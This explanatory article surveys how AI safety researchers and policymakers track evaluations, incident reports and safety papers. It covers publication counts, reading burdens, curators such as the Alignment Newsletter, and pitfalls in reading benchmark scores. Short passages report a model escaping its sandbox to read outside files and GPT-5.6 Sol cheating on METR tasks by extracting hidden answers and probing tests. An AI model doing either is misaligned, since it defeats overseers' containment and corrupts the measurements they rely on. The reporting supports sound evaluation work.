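# How AI safety researchers and policymakers keep up with evaluations, incident reports and safety studies

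## What is there to read, and how much of it can one person read?

AI safety is the field of research and public policy concerned with how harm from artificial intelligence systems comes about, how likely it is, and what developers and governments can do to prevent it. People in the field include academics, staff at non-profit groups and at the companies that build the largest models, and officials in government testing bodies. Nearly all of them depend on reading about other people's work, because few have access to a model before its release and nobody can test every model or investigate every accident alone. Most of what they read is evaluations, incident reports and safety studies.

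### Evaluations, incident reports and safety studies

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, with a stated procedure and result. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that readers can compare models. The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a number of attempts during the test. Developers publish many of their own evaluations in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Other results come from third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. Results also come from AI safety institutes, government bodies, some with other names, that test advanced models and advise officials.

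System cards are not peer reviewed before they reach readers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Anthropic also engaged outside testers, including the non-profit METR, whose findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model adds little risk by speeding up AI research. Its contents list includes a review by Claude itself of the alignment assessment. These are real checks, but Anthropic arranged them and wrote the document.

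An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, though laws define it more narrowly. An incident report is a document about one incident, and an incident may have many reports. Some reports come from journalists, and others from the company whose system failed, the organisation that was harmed, or researchers who investigate afterwards. There is no common standard for checking them. Public databases collect these reports and add hundreds of incidents a year. Incident reports also appear in other documents. For example, in the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

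Safety studies are research papers on how to understand, train, test or restrain AI models, mostly by university researchers and company staff. Papers at the big conferences are peer reviewed, and the three leading machine-learning conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. Reviewers seldom repeat the experiments, and results cannot always be reproduced. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier attempt to reproduce AI papers, which succeeded for six of seven papers with shared code and data, and for five of fifteen with shared data only. Researchers also post preprints online before or without peer review, and posts on research forums are not peer reviewed either.

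### Who needs what

A researcher who wants to build a monitor that detects when a model misbehaves has to know whether anyone has tried her idea, on which model, and whether the code is available. She reads deeply on a narrow topic, and missing one paper may set her back months.

A government evaluator at an AI safety institute cares about procedural details that most readers skip. Anthropic tests snapshots of its model from several points in training, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and it reports some results for Fable 5.1 and others for Mythos 5.1. The evaluator cannot compare a score with his own results until he knows which version of the model produced it and in what harness.

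A regulator needs to know whether a company has done what the law requires. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a regulator may read the card to see whether the company followed that framework. The regulator also has to decide whether an incident passed the reporting threshold, the level of harm or risk above which the law requires a company to tell an authority. To decide this, the regulator needs dates, causes and a measure of the harm, which a newspaper story may not include.

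A legislator's adviser with no technical training may have one afternoon to find out whether AI models help people make weapons. In the four-page executive summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The adviser would need more than an afternoon to read enough other documents to learn whether other testers agree and how good their evidence is. Waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late, and people call the choice between waiting and acting on weak evidence an evidence dilemma.

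### How many studies there are

Safety research has grown partly because AI research as a whole has grown. Coakley and colleagues counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Safety research has grown faster than the rest of the field, though estimates of how much faster vary by source.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, collected 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main tracks between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three cover the ethics and social effects of AI. A language model classified each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning based on its title and abstract. A related model with longer instructions then removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side topic. This left 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024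 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. When Silva and Oduro repeated part of the work with a model from another family, the two models' decisions matched 98% of the time on which papers to keep after the first reading, but only 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central to the paper. Much of that 85% could be due to chance, so I would trust the upward trend more than the exact counts.

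Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, instead searched titles and abstracts for keywords including "safe", "harm", "threat" and "risk", along with terms for narrower topics such as toxicity, fairness and factual accuracy. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025 at the three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the main computational linguistics conferences. They had too many papers to validate the search by hand, and they say they care more about the trend than the precise numbers.

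A third count, from the post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* on the forum LessWrong, covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model classified the papers, labelling 9 as safety papers in 2019, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026. The 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place that year.

These totals conflict less than they seem to. Silva and Oduro reserve "safety" for work on aligning highly capable systems with human intentions, interpreting their internals, and securing them against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They would normally class a paper on a chatbot's racial bias as ethics and one on whether an image classifier works on blurred photographs as reliability. Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords match many papers of both kinds. Adding Silva and Oduro's 1,213 ethics papers for 2025 to their 1,282 safety papers gives 2,495, which is roughly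 in line with "over 2,000", although the two counts cover somewhat different conferences.

Silva and Oduro measured how the definition of safety affects which papers count as safety research. They compared their labels with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had counted robustness and uncertainty as safety. Of 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro's model classified 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

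The choice of venues explains most of the difference between 744 and 1,282, since the LessWrong post uses a similar definition and model but leaves out seven of Silva and Oduro's ten conferences. Silva and Oduro leave out workshops, journals, preprints, industry reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Omitting those tracks matters to anyone who follows evaluations, because new benchmarks often appear there.

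The growth rate also depends on the definition. Between 2022 and 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard's total a little more than tripled, while the total in the LessWrong post rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. In 2022, research on fairness and factual accuracy was already well established, but research on the narrower set of topics had barely reached the conferences.

By far the largest figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research, and reports growth of 312% over the period. ETO trained a classifier on a deliberately broad definition of AI safety and ran it on hundreds of millions of scholarly articles, including conference papers, with English titles and abstracts. It warns of false positives and calls the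 numbers estimates. Nobody can check them against an official list because, as ETO points out elsewhere, AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading research repositories.

Newer figures on ETO's *AI safety* page show how rough such estimates are. The page gives 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024, 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The earlier post put the American share at 30% of 45,000, or about 13,500. In a growing field, a period one year later should have had more American articles, but the number fell. ETO probably revised its data or its classifier between the two.

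### The arithmetic of reading

A total of 1,282 papers a year is about 25 a week. For comparison, Carol Tenopir, Donald King and colleagues have surveyed American researchers about their reading for decades. *Scholarly Article Seeking, Reading, and Use* (2015) reports that university scientists and social scientists estimated they read about 22 articles a month in 2012, or 264 a year, and spent around half an hour on each. An article counted as read if the respondent went past the title and abstract into the body. These figures are old and self-reported, and they include articles on any subject.

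At that rate, reading the 2025 conference papers that meet Silva and Oduro's narrow definition would take almost five years. The table gives the reading time for each count, based on the same half-hour.

| Count | Safety papers a year | Papers a week | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, 2025 | 744 | 14 | 7 |
| Silva and Oduro, 2025 | 1,282 | 25 | 12 |
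| Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2025 | over 2,000 | over 38 | over 19 |
| ETO, yearly average for 2019–2024 | about 9,300 | about 180 | about 90 |

Someone with almost no other duties could read for twelve hours a week. But that would cover only the peer-reviewed conference papers, and according to the LessWrong post, a large part of safety work appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts.

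Three system cards that Anthropic published between April and September 2026 total about 770 pages. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) gives the length of the April card, for Claude Mythos Preview, as 244 pages. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* lists 319 pages for the next card, a second-hand figure but the only one available. In the September card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the last entry in the contents list begins on page 210. At two minutes a page, the three cards would take about 26 hours to read, and other developers publish cards as well.

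Developers sometimes revise system cards after publishing them, so people who have already read a card may need to go back to it. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication. It removed a quotation attributed to the new model that had come from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6, and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it on 9 September, adding to its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and explaining how one of the tests related to the model's training.

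Medicine ran into this problem earlier and on a larger scale. *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day*, a 2010 paper by Hilda Bastian, Paul Glasziou and Iain Chalmers, takes its title from the daily output of clinical research. Some three decades earlier, when the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane complained that doctors had no critical summaries of trials, about 14 trial reports appeared each day. Medicine responded with systematic reviews, which are summaries of all the studies on one question, with a method for finding and judging them that reviewers fix in advance. Even with eleven new reviews a day, only a small minority of trials were covered by an up-to-date review in 2010. Bastian and colleagues called for fewer unnecessary trials and quicker ways of reviewing the rest. On ETO's broad definition, AI safety produces about 25 articles a day, a third of the number of trials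 in 2010. That comparison may understate the difficulty of keeping up with AI safety, because clinical trials are similar enough for reviewers to combine their results, while safety studies differ widely in the models, tasks and measures they use.

### Whether most of it can go unread

Nobody needs to read all 1,282 papers, so the total may be a poor measure of one person's reading load. A specialist may need only a few. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Only 28 papers in six years deal mainly with scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or control (keeping a model in check even if it is working against its developers). A government evaluator interested in those topics could read all 28 in two days.

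It is hard to identify the 28. Silva and Oduro found 14 papers on scheming and deception and 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The LessWrong post covers fewer conferences but lists 34 papers on the first topic and 55 on the second. Part of the gap comes from its longer period, which includes 2019 and most of 2026, but the two classifiers may also have defined the topics differently. A reader who relied on one list could miss papers on the other.

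The ten conferences accepted 20,160 papers in 2025. Building a list by hand, at one minute for each title and abstract, would take 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A keyword search is faster, but it can return papers that use "alignment" to mean the matching of images or "bias" to mean a statistical quantity, which is why Silva and Oduro used a language model.

Readers who follow only the organisations they already know would now miss most safety work. That approach would have worked tolerably well in 2019, when five of the nine safety papers in the LessWrong post had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the post's list. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. The search missed about a tenth of the links, by the post's estimate, which is too few to change the conclusion.

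Another shortcut is to wait and read what others cite. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already highly cited, and new papers become less likely to reach that status. Chu and Evans attribute this to overloaded readers falling back on well-known work, which makes it harder for new ideas to get attention. The evidence is correlational, and AI safety is much smaller than the largest fields they studied.

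Attention in AI safety is very uneven. In ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024, 14% of articles with American authors are in the most-cited tenth of articles, and they account for about two thirds of the citations. Such skew is common in science, and these figures do not prove that overload causes it. But a reader who chooses papers by citations will see only a small part of the field. Papers also take time to collect citations, probably too long for an evaluator preparing to test next month's model.

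## How do researchers find the work that matters to them?

Researchers who cannot wait for a new paper to accumulate citations have to learn about it from a person or program that has already selected it. The main sources differ in who or what selects the papers, and each tends to leave out different work.

| Route | Who selects | By what criterion | Usual delay | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
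| Colleagues | People who know the reader's project | Use to that project | From before publication to months after | Work outside their circle |
| Social media | Authors, popular accounts, a ranking algorithm | Interest and popularity | Hours | Papers that nobody promotes |
| Forums | Users, by posting and voting | Interest to that community | Hours to days | Academic papers that nobody posts there |
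| Paper alerts | Software | Match with the reader's interests | About a day | Unfamiliar topics, system cards, blog posts |
| Conferences | Peer reviewers | Novelty and soundness | Months | Rejected or unsubmitted work |
| Newsletters | One editor or a few | The editor's view of what is important | Days to weeks | Whatever the editor does not read or value |
| Yearly reviews | A small team | Fit with a list of research topics | Up to a year | Work that fits no topic on the list |

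### Colleagues, feeds and alerts

Colleagues can pass on ideas that no search would find. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 experts, began from the observation that many ideas in the field are never written down and circulate over lunch at AI companies and shared offices. That favours people who work in those places. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* (Thibodeau et al., 2022) quotes a researcher who spent less than 2% of their time discussing ideas and found it the most valuable thing they did, but lacked a network to do more of it.

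For people without such a network, social media is the nearest substitute. On LessWrong, an answer to *What are the best non-LW places to read on alignment progress?* suggests that following the right people on Twitter (now X) is probably the best option, because researchers often post threads explaining their new papers. A few accounts that share other people's papers have very large followings. *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024) examines two of them and reviews earlier research on whether sharing a paper increases its citations. An early medical study found that social media attention predicted citations, but later randomised trials found no significant effect. Those trials covered fields where people post fewer preprints and use X less, so their results may not apply to AI.

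Much safety work first appears on the Alignment Forum, where only approved researchers can post, and is cross-posted to LessWrong. About half of the 22 respondents to a survey by Thibodeau and colleagues mainly published their research on the Alignment Forum. The true share is probably lower, since the survey team recruited respondents through its own post. *Unintentional AI safety research* argues that this concentration has a drawback, because mainstream AI researchers produce safety-relevant results without labelling them as such, and safety researchers do not look for them systematically.

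Paper alerts could fill some of that gap. *Scholar Inbox* (2025) describes a service that ranks each day's new papers by a user's interests, and also ranks posters at large machine-learning conferences so that visitors can plan a route. Its users rated the daily digest as their favourite feature. Ranking alone may not be enough to make people read. *From Who You Know to What You Read* (2022) reports that scientists face long, monotonous lists with little sign of why a paper deserves attention, and may give up on them. In a large online trial, adding messages that linked each paper to authors the reader already knew increased engagement, but such messages also steer readers back towards familiar people.

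Newcomers don't yet know which authors to follow, and they have no reading history for recommendation software to learn from. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) instead has readers state their topics, then ranks the day's preprints on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI, using records of earlier work. One newcomer wrote *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* after finding no clear way to locate relevant papers, and would have been helped by such a tool.

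### The Alignment Newsletter

The best-documented newsletter in the field is the Alignment Newsletter. Rohin Shah started it in 2018, while he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. At a CHAI seminar, someone proposed that members take turns finding new papers for the group. Shah was already doing this for himself, so he offered to do it for everyone. After circulating the newsletter internally for almost two months, he opened it to the public.

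He found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that recommends preprints. By April 2019, Twitter had begun to show him attention-grabbing posts instead of research. Arxiv Sanity, his main source for academic work, had more or less stopped working, and he didn't know why. He asked his readers whether they knew a better way to find papers.

Shah kept his summaries and opinions of alignment papers in a large spreadsheet, and he regarded the weekly email, which a script generated from it, as a by-product. He searched the spreadsheet a couple of times a week to remind himself what he had thought of a paper or to begin a literature review. He later advised busy readers to search it whenever they came across a new title.

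Each issue of the newsletter took Shah about 15 hours. Two other researchers, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, contributed another two to five hours. Shah could usually decide within five minutes whether to include an item, but reading and summarising it took far longer. Over the first year he spent 700 to 800 hours on the project, and he estimated that he would have spent about half of that time reading and summarising papers anyway.

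After a year the newsletter had 889 subscribers, although Shah estimated that there were only 100 to 200 safety researchers, including those in policy. To find out who the other subscribers were, he looked up 25 subscribers at random. Six were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the risks he wrote about, and he could not find another five. People outside CHAI commented on the content only once every three or four weeks.

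Some readers answered Shah's appeal for feedback. One said that without the newsletter they would not know how to find all the new papers and posts. They suggested that readers had been silent because those who read by email would never see a comment on the forum, and because Shah avoided strong criticism, so there was seldom anything that urgently needed correcting. Another reader, who built infrastructure for researchers, looked at the newsletter only now and then and would have preferred a quarterly or yearly overview.

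Shah hoped the newsletter led researchers to follow more subfields than they otherwise would. But he thought it "entirely possible" that it only improved his own reputation, in which case it was not worth his time. He kept writing it mainly because people in the field thanked him. He also considered whether it could do harm, since nearly everyone in the field seemed to read it. Readers might all adopt a belief because it had appeared there, then treat one another's agreement as further evidence. He thought the danger was small because each issue contained too much for any one idea to spread that way, except for big ideas that he repeated often.

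In September 2019, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced eight active summarisers, a formal application process and optional pay for everyone who helped. Georg Arndt took over as publisher. The extra writers brought the newsletter back to a weekly schedule after a summer of fortnightly issues.

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) reports that the newsletter had grown to 2,443 subscribers, but that more than half of the nine contributors had stopped writing and the rest wrote only occasionally. Shah was covering fewer articles per issue than two years earlier, although more were coming out. His views on alignment had settled, and he now chose articles partly because they agreed with those views. He warned readers that other researchers would choose quite different articles and that inclusion should not be taken as a judgment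 of quality. When a paper didn't impress him, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. He was still as unsure of the newsletter's impact as he had been in 2019.

Subscriptions to the *Alignment Newsletter* passed 2,600 in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on it. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast, its audio edition, lists an issue titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!" in early July and another on 21 July, which is still the newest in its episode list. Falling demand does not explain the lack of later episodes.

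### What readers can use in 2026

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, comes closest to covering everything. *Who I Follow*, a 2026 post by a newsletter writer who spends several hours a day keeping up with AI, puts him first among 38 recommended sources and advises skimming his posts. His 11 posts from the first half of April came to about 97,000 words, or about three hours of reading a week at 250 words a minute.

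Even Mowshowitz cannot keep up with the field. In *AI #156 Part 1*, published in February 2026, he called his pace unsustainable, said he would raise his bar for inclusion again, and told readers to skip sections that did not concern them. His selection depends partly on what other people are discussing. When Google and Meta released new models in October, he promised in *AI #190* to report fully on each one's capabilities only if the model proved good enough or attracted enough discussion. That is a sensible way to ration his time, but it does little to help readers find important work that nobody has noticed yet.

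Import AI, by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, examines a few papers or topics in depth each week. AI Safety at the Frontier, a monthly digest by Johannes Gasteiger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, focuses on safety papers. Its January issue (*AI Safety at the Frontier*, 2026) opens with a list of one-sentence findings. One is that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to a model's training cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. A reader can get through the list in a minute or two and decide which papers to open, but Gasteiger can feature only a small fraction of each month's safety papers.

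Clark and Gasteiger both work for a company whose research competes for space in their newsletters. This does not prove that they favour it, but readers cannot easily check. One of Shah's readers raised a similar concern in 2019 and suggested an independent publisher so that nobody would have to worry about a company's spin.

The website AISafety.com keeps a list meant to help people choose among these sources. It introduced the list in March 2025 with the post *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc*. In March 2026, *Media channels* (2026) included more than a dozen newsletters, along with forums, blogs, podcasts, books and video channels. Some, such as a monthly digest on AI evaluation and a fortnightly one on the European Union's AI Act, are for specialists. Many others are introductions for the general public, which a working researcher can ignore.

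Yearly reviews are much slower, but they can show how a paper fits into the field. Arb Research, a consultancy, reviewed technical safety work for 2025 with funding from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. It sorted papers by research agenda, described what each large company's safety teams were doing, and asked readers to report anything important it had missed. The team admits the result is "still too long to read" and provides a spreadsheet version, so most people will probably use it the way Shah used his. For policy readers, ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* is much more selective and opens with weapons risks, company safeguards and an AI-run cyber espionage campaign.

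These sources also depend on one another. Someone who wrote an earlier series of yearly reviews said in a forum comment that he checked organisations' websites, followed citations in both directions, asked organisations what he had missed, came across things on Facebook and Twitter, and read Shah's newsletter. Shah relied on newsletters and Twitter himself. If the first few readers missed a paper, the yearly reviewer could therefore miss it too.

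### What researchers say about their own habits

In *How do you follow AI (safety) news?* (September 2024), Peter Hartree asked readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum how they kept up. He had noticed that people working in AI safety, including leaders in the field, sometimes learned of important papers, facts or organisations months or years later than they would have liked. He gave no names or examples, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much harm it does.

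Hartree said he checked Twitter and an AI news digest most days, along with private chat groups and narrated forum posts. He saved anything promising to a reading list and read about a fifth of it. He very rarely missed a big story, but guessed that each week he missed several things he would really have liked to know and learned many he did not need. He considered two weekly newsletters fairly essential but did not read them reliably because they went to an overflowing folder.

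Only five other people replied on the EA Forum. One relied on Mowshowitz, who in his experience covered almost everything important, and another recommended Transformer, a weekly news summary. Two others, one of whom had the same problems as Hartree, linked to their own lists. The fifth was promoting the AISafety.com page. This evidence comes from a small group of forum readers who chose to answer. It is unlikely to include researchers who get everything they need from colleagues or who have stopped trying to keep up.

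Some people in the field worry instead about taking in too much information. In *Consume less AI safety news*, Dahlgren argues that she and others in the safety community do this while forming their views, partly because a fast-moving field is exciting. Her evidence is also personal observation. The two complaints are compatible, since someone can follow the news all day and still miss a paper that bears on their project.

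Two surveys from 2022 give somewhat better evidence than the thread. The 22 respondents to a survey by Thibodeau and colleagues said they spent most of their time reading, writing, brainstorming and talking to colleagues. They felt there was too much to read and wanted summaries. The host of the AI X-risk Research Podcast ran a larger survey, in which 99 people rated alignment resources from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). He kept his role quiet because his podcast was one of the resources being rated.

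People paid to do technical alignment research rated conversations with other researchers at conferences 3.1 on average, and the Alignment Newsletter 3.2. The host also calculated a total for each resource by multiplying its average by the number of people who had used it. By this measure, conversations came first among paid researchers and talks second, while the newsletter fell outside the top five. The newsletter's total was at most 19, so no more than about six paid researchers can have rated it. Among people trying to enter the field, the newsletter came second.

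That is relevant to Shah's doubts about whether the newsletter helped researchers. The few professionals who rated it thought highly of it, but by then most of its readers seem to have been newcomers. The sample is far too small to resolve those doubts, and the survey began before the newsletter returned from its long break. Neither survey asked whether people had missed important work, or for how long. Finding out would require asking a representative sample of researchers when they first heard of specific papers that later proved important.

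### Relying on one curator

A well-read curator offers judgement that an alert service cannot. Shah argued that researchers write up work they believe in, and often write to impress, so an opinion from someone uninvolved helps readers judge a result's value. A curator who has followed a topic for years can also recognise an old idea under a new name. A single curator can publish within days, without waiting for a committee.

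The danger of relying on one writer is that the writer can stop. Shah's newsletter ended with more subscribers than ever, and a separate series of weekly EA Forum summaries went on hiatus when its writer took on a new role. Short absences also interrupt coverage. In *AI #188*, Mowshowitz told readers he would not cover breaking news for several days while at a conference, because he does not write on trips. A week later, in *AI #189*, he postponed a topic "for triage reasons". In *AI #196*, after a holiday in November, he still owed readers a capabilities report on OpenAI's newest models. The following week, in *AI #197*, he was working seven days a week and had not caught up.

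Adding curators helps less if they all read the same things. After starting his thread, Hartree built an app that collects every tweet mentioned in his favourite newsletters. It saved him from scrolling through Twitter, but he acknowledged that it only repackaged the newsletter writers' choices.

Curators are most likely to miss academic work, because those who start from forums and familiar names will overlook many papers from outside the known safety organisations. Coverage of work in languages other than English is worse. Only one of the 38 sources in *Who I Follow*, ChinaTalk, deals mainly with China, and it is in English. The AISafety.com list includes ChinAI, in which Jeff Ding translates Chinese writing on AI every week, and AI Safety in China, from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. Neither list has a comparable newsletter on research in Japanese, Korean or French.

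Because a curator and an alert service have different weaknesses, it is reasonable to use both. The curator can point out important work in areas the reader does not follow, and the alert service can catch obscure papers on the reader's own topic, including those by unknown academics. No study has tested this combination on safety researchers.

More good curators may be hard to find, even with money to pay them. After Shah's newsletter stopped, a LessWrong user proposed that the site hire part-time staff to post links to all relevant research and put together a new newsletter. He thought this would not take someone of Shah's competence. Another user disagreed, saying that summarising well is really hard and that having interesting opinions about the papers is even harder.

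Shah's experience supports only part of that reply. He found new contributors easier to train than he had expected, and most wrote a fair number of good summaries, so people can learn to summarise. Paying them did not keep them writing. However, Shah did not try to replace those who left, because by then he wanted the newsletter to reflect his own views. Those views came from years of research, and the people best able to form such views usually have their own research to do. Shah thought a full-time researcher did more good by doing research than by summarising other people's.

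## How can a reader tell whether an evaluation result can be trusted?

Newsletters, alerts and colleagues often report an evaluation as a model's name and a single number. Before using the number, an expert reader usually asks the same questions about how the testers arrived at it.

| Question | What it can catch |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model, at which settings? | A result for a model that the public cannot use |
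| In what harness? | A score that owes as much to the software as to the model |
| How many attempts? | A difference that chance could explain |
| How did the testers score it? | Cheating that counts as success |
| Were the tasks sound, and new to the model? | Broken tasks and remembered answers |
| Does the test measure what its name suggests? | A narrow skill presented as a broad one |
| Could the model tell that it was a test? | Good behaviour that may not last outside the test |
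| Who ran it, with what access, and who could block publication? | Problems that nobody could look for or report |

### The model and the harness

Developers may test the same model at different settings for different purposes. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which reflect most everyday use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the model's upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but a reader cannot conclude from these results that the model is safe at the settings where it is most capable.

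Outside testers sometimes receive a version of a model that the public never gets. For example, some cyber evaluations use models with reduced safeguards to measure their underlying capability (OpenAI, 2026). A high score on such a test helps readers judge what would happen if the safeguards failed, but it does not mean that an ordinary user could get the same help.

The harness can matter more than the settings. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score came from its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning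 between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at the maximum setting and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter two settings lower. At maximum effort in both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness but still 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

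ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its own developer built for it. A reader who wants to rank companies needs the Standard score, but one worried about what Astra could do in the wrong hands needs the Provider Adapter score, because a capable attacker would use the best tools available.

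Many people mixed up results from the two harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread most widely set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web admitted that it had also printed the comparison without this caveat. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much Sol gained from retained reasoning and condensed conversations. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

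### The number of attempts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reports that one version of a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts say little about a model's true rate. The Wilson interval shows how little. It gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the limits are:

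(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. Three successes in ten attempts give a range of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%. A true rate of 45%, for example, would fit both results.

Two versions can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a reader can compare the counts directly with Fisher's exact test. It gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both versions were equally good, which here is about 37%. These counts alone do not establish an improvement, though the later version may well be better and other tests may show it. The testers would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. That can be expensive; Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

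A reader should also check whether a score averages all the attempts or counts only the best one. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The average matters to a company that wants to rely on the model, but the chance of at least one success matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

### Scoring

METR's main measure of capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. It also put code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

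METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raises the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. If METR discards the attempts in which Sol cheated, the estimate is 71 hours, but the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours because this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

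METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate Sol, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits Sol for something other than solving the task. METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the judgment is only partly independent.

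Published scores can change after people cite them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes. In March, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* with a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Articles written before March still contain the old values, so it is safer to take a number from METR's current page and give the date.

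### The tasks

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems, and automated tests decide whether each fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

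That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The share for the whole benchmark could be higher, but the 59.4% figure can't be applied to it because OpenAI chose to audit problems on which models did badly. Even 16% makes small differences between the best models meaningless.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This inflates scores, while flawed tests lower them, and a reader can't tell which effect is larger for a particular model. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and may have had its own reasons for wanting to retire it. But the research group Epoch AI also rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in September.

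A benchmark with sound tasks may still measure something other than what its name suggests, which researchers call a problem of construct validity. For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining them clearly. About 27% relied on convenient material, such as existing benchmarks or human exams. Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models, so the problem with AISI's ten attempts is common.

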